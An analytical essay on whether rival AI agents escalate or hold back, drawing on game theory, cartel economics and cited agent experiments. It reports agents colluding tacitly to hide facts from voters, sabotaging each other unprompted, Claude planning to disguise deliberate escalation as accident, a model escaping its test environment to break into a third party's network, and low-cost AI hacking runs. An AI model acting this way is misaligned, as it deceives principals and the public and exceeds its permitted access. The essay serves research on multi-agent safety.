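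A truce between campaigns could harm voters. If Brandt has failed to pay taxes, Alvarez's advertisements harm Brandt but give voters useful information. Suppose Brandt's agent has found an equally awkward fact about Alvarez, and each agent notices that the other goes quiet whenever it does. Both facts could then stay hidden without the agents exchanging any messages. Brandt's staff would be pleased with the calm campaign, and outsiders could not tell whether the agents were holding back or had nothing to use. Wachob raised the same objection to the People's Pledge, but that pledge was public, so voters could at least judge it.

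Fake recordings and sabotage hurt the rival without benefiting outsiders, so a truce over them does outsiders no harm. Price cuts and accurate criticism also hurt the rival, but they benefit customers and voters. An agent told only to avoid damaging fights has no reason to distinguish between the two kinds of attack. Anthropic's own agents agreed to stop sabotaging each other in one experiment and to stop undercutting each other's prices in another. A principal who wants the first kind of truce without the second has to say so in the agent's instructions.

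## Which features of AI agents make escalation more or less likely?

Anthropic's turf wars and Payne's nuclear crises differed in too many ways to show which property of an agent made it attack or hold back. Economists have studied some of the likely properties for decades, though mostly in firms and students. For the others, we have little evidence beyond reasoning from how agents work.

### Fast replies, when both sides see clearly

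A quick reply shortens the time during which an attacker profits. In the condition for restraint, δ is the weight a side gives to the next round, and the next round comes sooner when agents react faster. Let Δ be the time between moves and r the rate at which the future loses weight. Then

δ = exp(−rΔ).

If r is 0.1 per week and Alvarez and Brandt can each respond once a week, δ is 0.905. With daily responses it is 0.986, and with hourly ones 0.9994. The threshold for δ stays the same, because all four payoffs shrink in proportion to the length of a round. When each side in the governor's race loses 0.1 from mutual attack, the threshold is 0.909, so restraint narrowly fails if they respond weekly and holds comfortably if they respond daily.

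Laboratory data support this. Friedman and Oprea had people play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which each player could see the other's moves. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) reports that the median rate of cooperation in this experiment reached 90 percent when players could change their moves almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could change them only once. The players cooperated even though the game had a fixed end, presumably because betraying someone in the last second earns only a second's worth of profit.

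In an election, by contrast, the whole outcome depends on what voters think on one day, so a smear that appears in the last hour can still bring its full benefit, however fast Brandt's agent is.

### Fast replies to noisy evidence

Brandt can see Alvarez's television advertisements, but not the private messages that Alvarez's agent sends to voters. Brandt's staff may see only that support for Brandt is slipping, which could be Alvarez's doing or normal fluctuation.

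Green and Porter (1984) analyzed the same problem in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold too much, or that customers bought less. The firms can still sustain a cartel if they limit their sales while the price stays above some level, fight a price war for a set period when it falls below that level, and then limit their sales again. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms have to fight them anyway, because a firm that expected the others to excuse a low price would start cheating.

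When rivals answer each apparent attack with a fixed period of retaliation, those that check for attacks more often can spend much more time fighting over false alarms. Suppose one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm and each alarm sets off two weeks of attacks. Rivals who check once a day fight for 14 days in every 1,014, or 1.4 percent of the time. Agents that check 1,000 times a day get a false alarm after about one day of peace, so they fight for 14 days in every 15, or 93 percent of the time. If they instead retaliate only for the time it takes to make 14 checks, about 20 minutes, the share falls back to 1.4 percent. Fast agents therefore need shorter punishments, and rules that people wrote for conflicts that unfold over weeks could keep them fighting almost constantly.

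That calculation assumes a fast check is as reliable as a slow one, but a shorter interval usually provides less information. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) separated the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between moves, and quicker reports of what happened, which people tend to treat as the same. The three changes do have the same effect when players see each other's actions perfectly, but moving more often can hurt cooperation when they don't.

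For example, suppose Alvarez's hidden attacks lower an hourly measure of Brandt's support by a fifth of its standard deviation, the usual size of its random swings. Brandt's agent retaliates whenever the measure falls two standard deviations below normal. It will retaliate about 3.6 times in 100 hours of constant attacks and about 2.3 times in 100 hours without any, so Alvarez is punished about two-thirds as often for holding back as for attacking. If the agent instead averages the measure over the 100 hours, the random swings largely cancel out. Retaliating only when that average falls two of its own, much smaller, standard deviations below normal gives the agent a 50 percent chance of catching constant attacks and still only a 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm.

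Waiting may not solve the problem for Brandt's agent if both sides can act in the meantime. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). If the first readings look good, each side can attack a little with small risk of failing the final test. If they look bad, each expects the other to help repair them. Both therefore attack from the start. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that restraint is impossible when noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, both sides can react quickly, and the information depends only on the total of their actions. Restraint works best at some intermediate reaction speed, since very slow replies give a defector too much time to profit.

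In the model by Pearce and colleagues, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz summarise it, fast players can still cooperate to a limited extent if sudden events signal bad news, such as an alarm that goes off mainly when someone attacks. If sudden events signal only good news, fast players can't cooperate at all, because good news gives them nothing to punish. On this reasoning, fast AI agents should find it easier to keep a truce over break-ins, which set off alarms, than over covert attempts to influence voters.

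Bigoni and colleagues tested the timing result on 96 participants. In each pair, both players chose whether to sell three or four units and saw only the resulting price. One player's switch moved the price by 1, but random shocks moved it by at least that much 44 percent of the time. Players could change their choice every period, every second period or every third, with δ at 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74 respectively. All three values exceed the 0.5 that the basic condition would require if players saw each other's choices. With the noise, restraint was possible in theory only at the middle speed.

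Overall, the three groups of players held back in 25, 25 and 21 percent of choices, which is not a reliable difference. The fastest players held back most in the early games, but their restraint declined with experience. By the last two of seven games, the middle group held back most, though its lead over the fastest group could be chance. The mathematics is therefore much firmer than the evidence that people behave this way, and whether AI agents do is an open question.

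### One misreading in a thousand

In Green and Porter's model, every firm sees the same price, so they all know when a price war begins and ends. A private misreading is worse because only one side believes an attack took place.

AI agents have misread each other's intent. In Anthropic's turf war, agents with conflicting instructions took each other for saboteurs. Defenders could also misread why an agent broke into their network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into a third party's working network. The report calls it the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. If the network had belonged to a rival government, its defenders would have had good reason to think that someone had ordered an attack.

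At any given error rate, agents that interact more often will misread each other more often. The actual rate is unknown, but suppose one exchange in 1,000 is misread as a provocation. Rivals who interact once a day would go about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, on average before the first misreading, while agents with 1,000 exchanges a day would go about one day. Over a 60-day campaign, the slower rivals would have about a 6 percent chance of any misreading, while the agents should expect about 60. To reduce their risk to 6 percent, the agents would have to misread only one exchange in a million.

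What follows depends on how the agents respond. Under strict tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move. Suppose Brandt's agent mistakes a harmless message for an attack in the first exchange:

| Exchange | Alvarez's agent | Brandt's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back, but sees an attack |
| 2 | Holds back | Attacks |
| 3 | Attacks | Holds back |
| 4 | Holds back | Attacks |

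The two then take turns attacking until one misreads the other again. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), each averages 2.5 per exchange instead of 3. If the agents are just as likely to miss an attack as to detect one that didn't happen, the next misreading is as likely to lead to constant mutual attack as to end the attacks. Over a very long contest, each side ends up attacking half the time and averaging 2.25, the same as if both chose at random, and rarer mistakes only delay this result.

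A feud ends when one agent lets an attack go unanswered. Suppose each agent does this with probability g. In every round, one side has just been attacked, and if it doesn't retaliate, both sides hold back in the next round. A feud therefore lasts about 1/g rounds on average. If g = 0.1, that is ten rounds, which takes ten days for rivals that act once a day and less than 15 minutes for the fast agents.

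Too much forgiveness encourages deliberate attacks. If Alvarez attacks once and then returns to restraint, the attack gains 2 points. In the next exchange, Brandt's agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, in which case Alvarez gets 0 instead of 3. For very patient rivals, attacking brings no net gain as long as the expected loss, 3(1 − g), is at least 2, so g can be no higher than one third. At that limit, feuds last about three rounds.

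Some evidence from experiments with people supports forgiveness. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Fudenberg and others in which a computer sometimes carried out a different choice from the one the player made. Strategies that ignored a first attack and returned to cooperation after a short punishment did well. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) presents a theoretical model in which players forgive hostile acts but count them, and start a punishment only when the number looks suspicious. An AI agent could easily do this. If it expects one false alarm a day, it could set the limit at five, because five or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in nine months. But a rival who knows the limit can attack up to four times a day without being punished.

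Forgiveness also can't undo harm. Ten rounds of harsh advertisements may not matter much, but a fake recording keeps circulating after the agent that released it has stopped attacking.

### When both sides run the same model

A few companies supply most of the leading models, so rivals may well use the same one, and two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. If Alvarez's and Brandt's agents each misread one exchange in 1,000, both will misread the same exchange once in a million when their errors are independent, but once in 1,000 when their errors coincide completely.

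A mistake shared by both agents is harder to recover from than a mistake by one, because both attack at once. Under strict tit-for-tat, they both keep attacking, and each gets an average payoff of 1 per exchange instead of 2.5. If both forgive with probability 0.1, peace takes about 15 rounds instead of ten, because both have to stop attacking.

Shared errors can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose Brandt's staff have a second agent confirm every apparent attack before the first one retaliates. An independent checker with the same error rate would cut false provocations from one in 1,000 to one in a million. A copy that repeats 30 percent of the first agent's mistakes would cut them only to 300 in a million. Using a checker from a different supplier should help, unless the two suppliers trained their models in similar ways.

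These error rates are invented, but experiments have found copies of an agent behaving alike. Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment in one experiment and flooded a shared system in another. But the agents may have reasoned alike about their incentives rather than misread anything, so neither experiment shows how often copies misread a situation in the same way.

Similarity between agents also has advantages. Copies of one model are more likely to agree on whether a comparison of tax plans counts as an attack, and that agreement would have prevented the drift between the two campaigns. Mythos 5 made peace with its copies in nearly every run. It would be useful to know how it does against other models under the same conditions.

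### Can people stop the exchange?

At 1,000 exchanges a day, an exchange happens every 86 seconds. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a conflict and stop it, the agents complete about seven exchanges in that time. If each is 10 percent harsher than the last, the attacks become almost twice as harsh. Over an eight-hour night there would be 333 exchanges, and the agents would probably reach the limit of what their tools allow.

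In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, when escalating interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The programs acted faster than people could respond, but they followed fixed trading rules. The essay also describes a hypothetical conflict between two states whose agents attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent learns that bolder intrusions work better, the defending agent learns to strike back, and the conflict grows without anyone having chosen it.

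Developers already use circuit breakers that call in a person when an agent crosses some threshold. Boulanin and colleagues object that these breakers usually monitor one company's agents, while the danger may come from how two companies' agents interact. A breaker on only one side also leaves that side exposed, because if Brandt's agent stops and Alvarez's carries on, Brandt gets the worst payoff in the game.

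People don't have to supervise everything, however. If Brandt's staff approve only retaliation, and a restrained rival causes one false alarm a day, they have one decision to make each day instead of 1,000. Waiting an hour for their answer hardly weakens deterrence, since it reduces the weight of the punishment by less than a tenth of a percent at the discount rate used above. This works for advertisements but less well for an intrusion in progress, when an hour may be all the attacker needs. Human supervisors can also escalate a conflict, as headquarters did when it ended the truces in the trenches.

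### The price of an attack

The best available figures on how cheaply an agent can break into a network come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. The test used Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in an easier earlier test, left no deliberate way in.

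*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which models started on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. They had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research department's Windows systems, and AISI told them only the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

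The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

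The $168 therefore covers only running the model. A real attacker would have to spend more to get a model without safeguards, and might get caught. Results on harder targets are also less one-sided. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, or 38 percent, though GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 34.

Safeguards may not keep AI-assisted attacks difficult for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers an AISI analysis of models that anyone can download. These models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. They cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards. If the gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

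Cheap attempts can make an attack worth trying even when each attempt will probably fail. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for its easier test network. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $3,000, enough for 17 AI runs at $168 each. If each run had a one-in-ten chance against a well-defended target, and the runs were independent, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the runs may not be independent, because 17 copies of one model may all fail at the same obstacle, and the first failure may alert the defenders.

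Lower costs also make restraint harder to sustain. If attacking costs k per round, T and P both fall by k, and the threshold for δ becomes

(T − k − R) / (T − P).

With the usual payoffs, cutting k from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.475, a modest change for patient rivals. The cut matters more because it lets many new attackers take part, including some with nothing to lose from retaliation.

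A defender could spend the same $168 to attack its own network before anyone else does, and fix the weaknesses the agent finds. Whether this favours defence depends on how quickly the defender can make repairs, which AISI's test did not measure. There is data showing that attacks have become cheaper, but the claim that rivals will attack each other more as a result is still an inference.

### Who did it?

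A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker. Suppose that if Alvarez doesn't attack Brandt's network this month, somebody else will. Let a be the chance that Brandt punishes Alvarez when Alvarez is guilty, b the chance when Alvarez is innocent, and L the harm the punishment does. Attacking raises Alvarez's expected punishment by only

(a − b)L.

With a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and L = 10, the extra loss Alvarez expects from attacking, (a − b)L, is 5, enough to deter an attack that would gain 2. If Brandt retaliates on weaker evidence and b rises to 0.5, the extra loss falls to 1, and Alvarez does better by attacking. A victim who retaliates against the most likely suspect on weak evidence can therefore lose deterrence and start fights with innocent rivals.

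The makers of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem when they formed a cartel. They first agreed on a target price. When the price fell, they could tell that someone was selling too much, but not who. European executives blamed the American company ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was indeed overproducing. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the case to illustrate their theory, in which side payments alone can't rescue a cartel whose members see only the total. Here, the monthly reports also showed who had cheated and slowed the cartel's reaction to noisy prices.

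AI agents could make it harder to establish who is behind an attack, because they can work through rented computers and need no staff who might talk. They also add a doubt that the lysine makers didn't have, since even a correctly identified principal may not have ordered the attack. But agents often leave complete records of their instructions and actions, which could quickly show who was responsible. The principal usually holds those records, however, and has little reason to publish proof of guilt. Nobody has yet measured whether victims identify the source of an agent's attack less reliably than the source of a human's, so this mechanism rests on sound theory and a guess about the technology.

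### Could agents be steadier than people?

Easier monitoring would help with several of these problems. In the earlier example, Brandt's agent needed 100 hours of readings from one source to tell attacks from bad luck. If it could read 100 sources at once, it would get equally good evidence in one hour, provided the sources weren't all wrong at the same time. An agent could also compare every advertisement, website and public message a rival puts out, which no campaign staff has time to do. It still couldn't see private conversations, and a rival might interpret such thorough monitoring as preparation for an attack. Bigoni and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which people cooperated less when their information was noisier. This supports the idea that clearer information would help, but it is an inference that agents will provide it.

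Agents can also explain accidents within seconds. If Brandt's agent sends an apology and a log of the error before Alvarez's agent has replied, the feud may never begin. If rivals believed nine in ten such explanations, fast agents with one misreading a day would start a feud about every ten days. Some evidence suggests that explanations work, since the agents in Anthropic's turf war left apologies when they made peace. But an attacker can offer false apologies too, and gains more from them when agents accept excuses readily. In Payne's games, Claude planned to hide deliberate escalation behind the possibility of an accident.

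The last possible advantage is that an agent has no pride to defend after an insult. Angry people sometimes retaliate even when it leaves them worse off, and a principal could instruct an agent to retaliate only when it serves a purpose. But agents can act much like angry people, whatever they feel. In the turf war, they sabotaged each other unprompted and grew more aggressive over time.

Anger can also help deter attacks. Alvarez may leave a hot-tempered rival alone because that rival will retaliate even when it isn't in its interest. A calm agent that weighs each reply on its merits may let an attack pass, and Alvarez's agent can learn to rely on that. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended crisis against other models after they had learned to predict how far it would escalate.

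## How could rivals bind their agents to hold back?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side may have to limit its own options before it can restrain an opponent, a point that Patell and Guest (2026) take up in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Suppose Brandt's staff expect Alvarez's agent to release a smear on the last weekend and plan to strike before it can. If Alvarez makes the agent unable to attack first, Brandt loses that reason to strike, and Alvarez is safer.

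Such a limit is a commitment device only if Brandt can see it and believe it will hold. Even a public instruction against smears changes little if Alvarez's staff could delete it in a minute. The People's Pledge met both conditions because the candidates published it and each expected voters to punish a breach.

The limit should also depend on what the rival does. If Alvarez's agent could never attack, Brandt would get 5 by attacking and only 3 by holding back. Alvarez needs an agent that holds back if Brandt's agent does, and attacks otherwise. A rival can't read a candidate's mind to check a promise to behave that way, but may be able to check an agent by inspecting its program.

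### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed what happens when rivals' programs can read each other. Each campaign submits a program that reads the full text of the other's program, then either holds back or attacks on the campaign's behalf. Suppose both campaigns submit the same short program, which holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself and attacks otherwise.

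Both programs find a match, so both hold back and each side gets 3. If Brandt submits anything else, Alvarez's program attacks, and Brandt gets 1 at most. Neither campaign can gain by changing its program while the other keeps its own, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

This works in a single round without patience or later punishment, so it still works when both sides know the contest ends on election day. But mutual attack remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two programs that ignore each other's text and always attack are also in equilibrium. And in a strictly zero-sum contest, no outcome is better for both sides than mutual attack, whatever programs they use.

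Exact matching is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls these programs CliqueBots and notes that a CliqueBot and a slight variant of it attack each other. If Brandt's programmer renames a variable or adds a blank line, the two campaigns fight even though their programs mean the same thing. Rivals with different staff and suppliers would have to agree on every character of the program.

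Caspar Oesterheld proposed a repair in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program holds back with a small fixed probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and does the same.

Suppose both campaigns use this program with a probability of 5 percent. Alvarez's program usually simulates Brandt's, which usually simulates Alvarez's, and so on. This would never end without the fixed probability, which gives each program in the chain a 5 percent chance of holding back without simulating the other. The chain therefore stops after 20 programs on average. The program one level up copies the last program's choice, the next copies it in turn, and both campaigns end up holding back.

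If Brandt instead submits a program that always attacks, Alvarez's program holds back only 5 percent of the time. Brandt can expect

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

which is much less than 3. With these payoffs, the fixed probability must not exceed one third, or Brandt would do better by attacking some of the time. The same limit applied to forgiveness in the repeated game, because Oesterheld's program is a one-round version of tit-for-tat.

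The program judges its opponent by its behavior rather than its code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program even cooperates with a different kind of program, one that holds back only if it can prove that the other side will. Such proofs are difficult or impossible when the opponent is a large neural network, so simulation is more practical for AI agents.

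Simulation is much harder with three candidates. Alvarez's program would have to simulate both Brandt's and Costa's, and each of those would simulate two more. If each program has a 5 percent chance of not simulating the others, it starts 1.9 simulations on average, which leads to about 600 at the tenth level.

Simulating a real agent also requires a working copy of it, including its instructions. Alvarez could use a copy of Brandt's agent to rehearse attacks until one succeeded. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops an alternative in which a language model reads the rival's program and judges roughly what it will do. But that judgment can be wrong, and a rival can write a program to mislead the model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and some of their strategies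 were cooperative and others deceptive.

### Fighting over something less harmful

Rivals who both want restraint may still fight over who gets what. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert and send the army, or let the other country have it and keep the army for defence. The payoffs are:

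| | Country B demands | Country B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country A demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now both countries change their instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and a country that wants the desert can only send its leader to claim it. If both leaders turn up, the commissions must count that as −3, the same as a war. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But two leaders arguing in a desert do no damage, so each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes stay the same.

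Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this one is safe because the countries don't need to know how likely a clash is. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for instance, the countries would have gone to war in one case out of 16, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country's new instructions must apply only if the other's do too, since a country without an army would lose 5 if the other had kept one.

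One side acting alone can also redirect threats. Suppose a competitor says it will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by telling it to object to the competitor burning $100 exactly as much as it objects to the advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get its way. If Bob's agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, Bob's reputation is unharmed.

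*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can respond to a harmless substitute threat as they would to an ordinary one. The study used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive harmless one, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than two other methods. One was to train the model further on examples. The other split the task into three separate requests: decide whether the text contains a substitute threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last request doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model has no basis for resisting it more than an ordinary threat. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other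 tasks.

Surrogate goals suit blackmail better than election campaigns. They depend on the competitor wanting to run the advertisements only to pressure Bob. In an election, Alvarez may want to run attack ads anyway because they might win votes, and burning campaign money instead would only help Brandt.

Rivals may also refuse a safe Pareto improvement that would benefit them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A side that no longer fears a clash may demand more, and its rival, expecting this, will refuse to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that each side will want to take part under certain assumptions about its beliefs. But the proof assumes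 that each side can check what the other would have demanded in other circumstances, which ordinary rivals can't do.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

In Chupilkin's experiment, agents that could exchange messages fought less often, although nothing bound them to keep their word. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agreements that were binding. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One had almost only red chips and the other almost only blue. A player that reached the goal got 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. A player that didn't reach it got nothing, and neither gained from the other's failure.

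The players could promise to pay for each other's later steps. A player could refuse to pay when its promise came due, or might have run out of chips. Across six models, players failed to keep 32 percent of their promises. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a binding contract. One type listed the squares that each player would pay for, and the game's software carried it out automatically. Another type left the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate AI model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the contract covered it. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in the following share of games:

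| Type of agreement | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code, and both covered slightly too few. Players with contracts in code made up the difference by trading further, but those with contracts in ordinary language made half as many extra deals, often because they thought the contract had already settled everything. A vague pact can therefore be worse than none. If Alvarez and Brandt agreed only to "no unfair attacks", they would make the same mistake of thinking everything was settled.

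Contracts written in code mostly helped the weaker side. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, they raised the other player's average score by 68 percent but didn't significantly change the first player's. A candidate with a comfortable lead might likewise see no reason to sign such a contract.

Each model played only against itself, and all but one played each board once per type of contract. The software enforced the contracts perfectly, and a player that could not pay what it owed under a contract written in code scored zero. Alvarez and Brandt would need a court, a company or somebody else to enforce their contract.

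### Mediators and deposits

A mediator can help without knowing what the agents will do by changing what principals gain from each choice. Suppose Alvarez and Brandt each leave a deposit of f with the mediator and lose it if they attack. Against a rival who holds back, attacking now yields 5 − f, while holding back yields 3. Against a rival who attacks, attacking yields 1 − f, while holding back yields 0. If f is more than 2, holding back is better in both cases, so both campaigns do so and recover their deposits.

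Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to step in earlier, when principals choose their agents. In their bargaining example, one party can add a tool that looks up market prices, and each party gets 3.90 when the tool is allowed. If a mediator bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that could have used it drops to 3.85 while the other rises to 4.62. The first party would agree to the ban only if the other, which gains 0.72, transferred at least 0.05 to it.

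A promised payment can also work even if it is never made. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two principals must each choose whether their agent will negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both choose language, the first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 for choosing language when the second doesn't. Language is then the first principal's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses language too, and the mediator never pays the bonus.

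The numbers are invented, and Madmon and Tennenholtz ran no experiment. The examples also assume that both sides trust the mediator to have the money and to judge breaches correctly. The People's Pledge needed no mediator because advertising costs were public. A deposit meant to deter covert messages to voters would need a mediator with access to both campaigns' agents.

### An AI that cannot attack

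Some people might choose an agent that is unable to exploit anyone. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a large population in which strangers meet in pairs and play a single prisoner's dilemma. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other person will. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one. People can see which AI a stranger has, but not whether the stranger is selfish.

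Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because otherwise they are too likely to meet someone selfish. The moral AI lowers this bar. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 when meeting another conditional cooperator, who sees the restriction and cooperates too. The user loses 1 when meeting a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting the moral AI is worthwhile for the first of them when

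5x > 1 − x,

or when x is above one sixth.

Selfish people can see the restriction too, and they attack. Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60 percent of them use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average, not counting the extra value they place on cooperating, while selfish people earn 1.8. They earn more because the moral AI gets others to cooperate, which gives selfish people someone to exploit. Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common over time when the people who hold them earn more. Conditional cooperators therefore shrink towards one sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants the moral AI.

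Making the restriction slightly less reliable doesn't prevent the decline in conditional cooperators. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the AI still reassures other cooperators and sometimes lets its user attack, so people keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5 percent. If other people notice the restriction only 80 percent of the time, it is less useful and the decline stops earlier, at about 21 percent.

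The decline need not happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. Selfish people may then adopt the moral AI too, because they need it to find partners, and if they do, both types earn 3. A shop can refuse to trade with an unrestricted agent, but Alvarez can't refuse to run against Brandt. This is all theory, and preferences might change far more slowly than AI products do. In a campaign, the danger comes sooner, because Brandt can exploit Alvarez's agent from the first week if it never attacks.

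### Restraint between states

Patell and Guest consider a much larger contest, in which the United States seems likely to develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival government might start a war to prevent this. Suppose the war would do the rival 30 units of harm and being overpowered would do it 100. War is then the better choice if the rival thinks its chance of being overpowered is above 30 percent. American promises could make war the worse choice without being fully convincing, for example by lowering the rival's estimate from 40 to 25 percent.

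Spending money to show good intentions would not make a government's promise of restraint credible. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay the same amount and attack later. A penalty that applies only after a breach can distinguish the two, but only if it exceeds what an aggressive government would gain from the breach. That gain could be enormous, and a penalty that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Leaders also change, and their aims may change once they have that much power.

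Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, because none would be enough alone. Some could start soon, while others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet:

| Proposal | How it would work | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI models | Models refuse to help overpower another country | Developers can't make refusals reliable, and broad ones would block useful research |
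| Give Congress more say over first strikes | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | Covert or very short operations could escape the rules |
| Keep American AI chips in another country | The US uses them remotely, and the host can seize or destroy them after a breach | The US might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They can't start a war | Either side might trick the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
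| Shut down key American assets automatically after a US first strike | The US can't avoid the penalty | A false alarm would punish an innocent country |

The last three would require the United States to give up some control over its own defence, which Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to accept today. Even a modest step, such as a Pentagon announcement of new limits on weapons designed by AI, might lead rivals to conclude that such weapons were close and speed up their own work.

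The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for automatic penalties. If any member reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which put the burden on those who wanted to stop the punishment. However, the deal restrained a country much weaker than those imposing the sanctions, while Patell and Guest want to restrain the strongest one.

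### How a principal could get around the limits

A campaign could show its rival a restrained agent and deploy a different one. It could keep its promise with one agent and attack with another, or change the agent's instructions after the inspection. Rivals might also hurry to lock in their own terms first. The devices hold up very differently against these problems:

| Device | A different agent is deployed | A second agent attacks | Instructions change later | A race to commit first |
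|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Fails | Fails | Fails unless both programs are locked | No advantage in going first |
| Surrogate goals | Fails | Fails if another agent decides whether to give in | Fails | Going early may be necessary |
| Contracts in code | Hold if they cover the act itself | Hold if they cover everything the principal runs | Hold | Both must sign, but may rush to set terms |
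| Deposits | Hold if the breach is visible | Hold if someone can trace the attack | Hold until repayment | Both must pay in |
| AI that cannot attack | Fails | Fails | Fails | The first to commit may be exploited |
| Penalties for states | Hold if the breach is visible | Hold if they cover hidden systems | New systems may escape them | Rivals may demand further limits |

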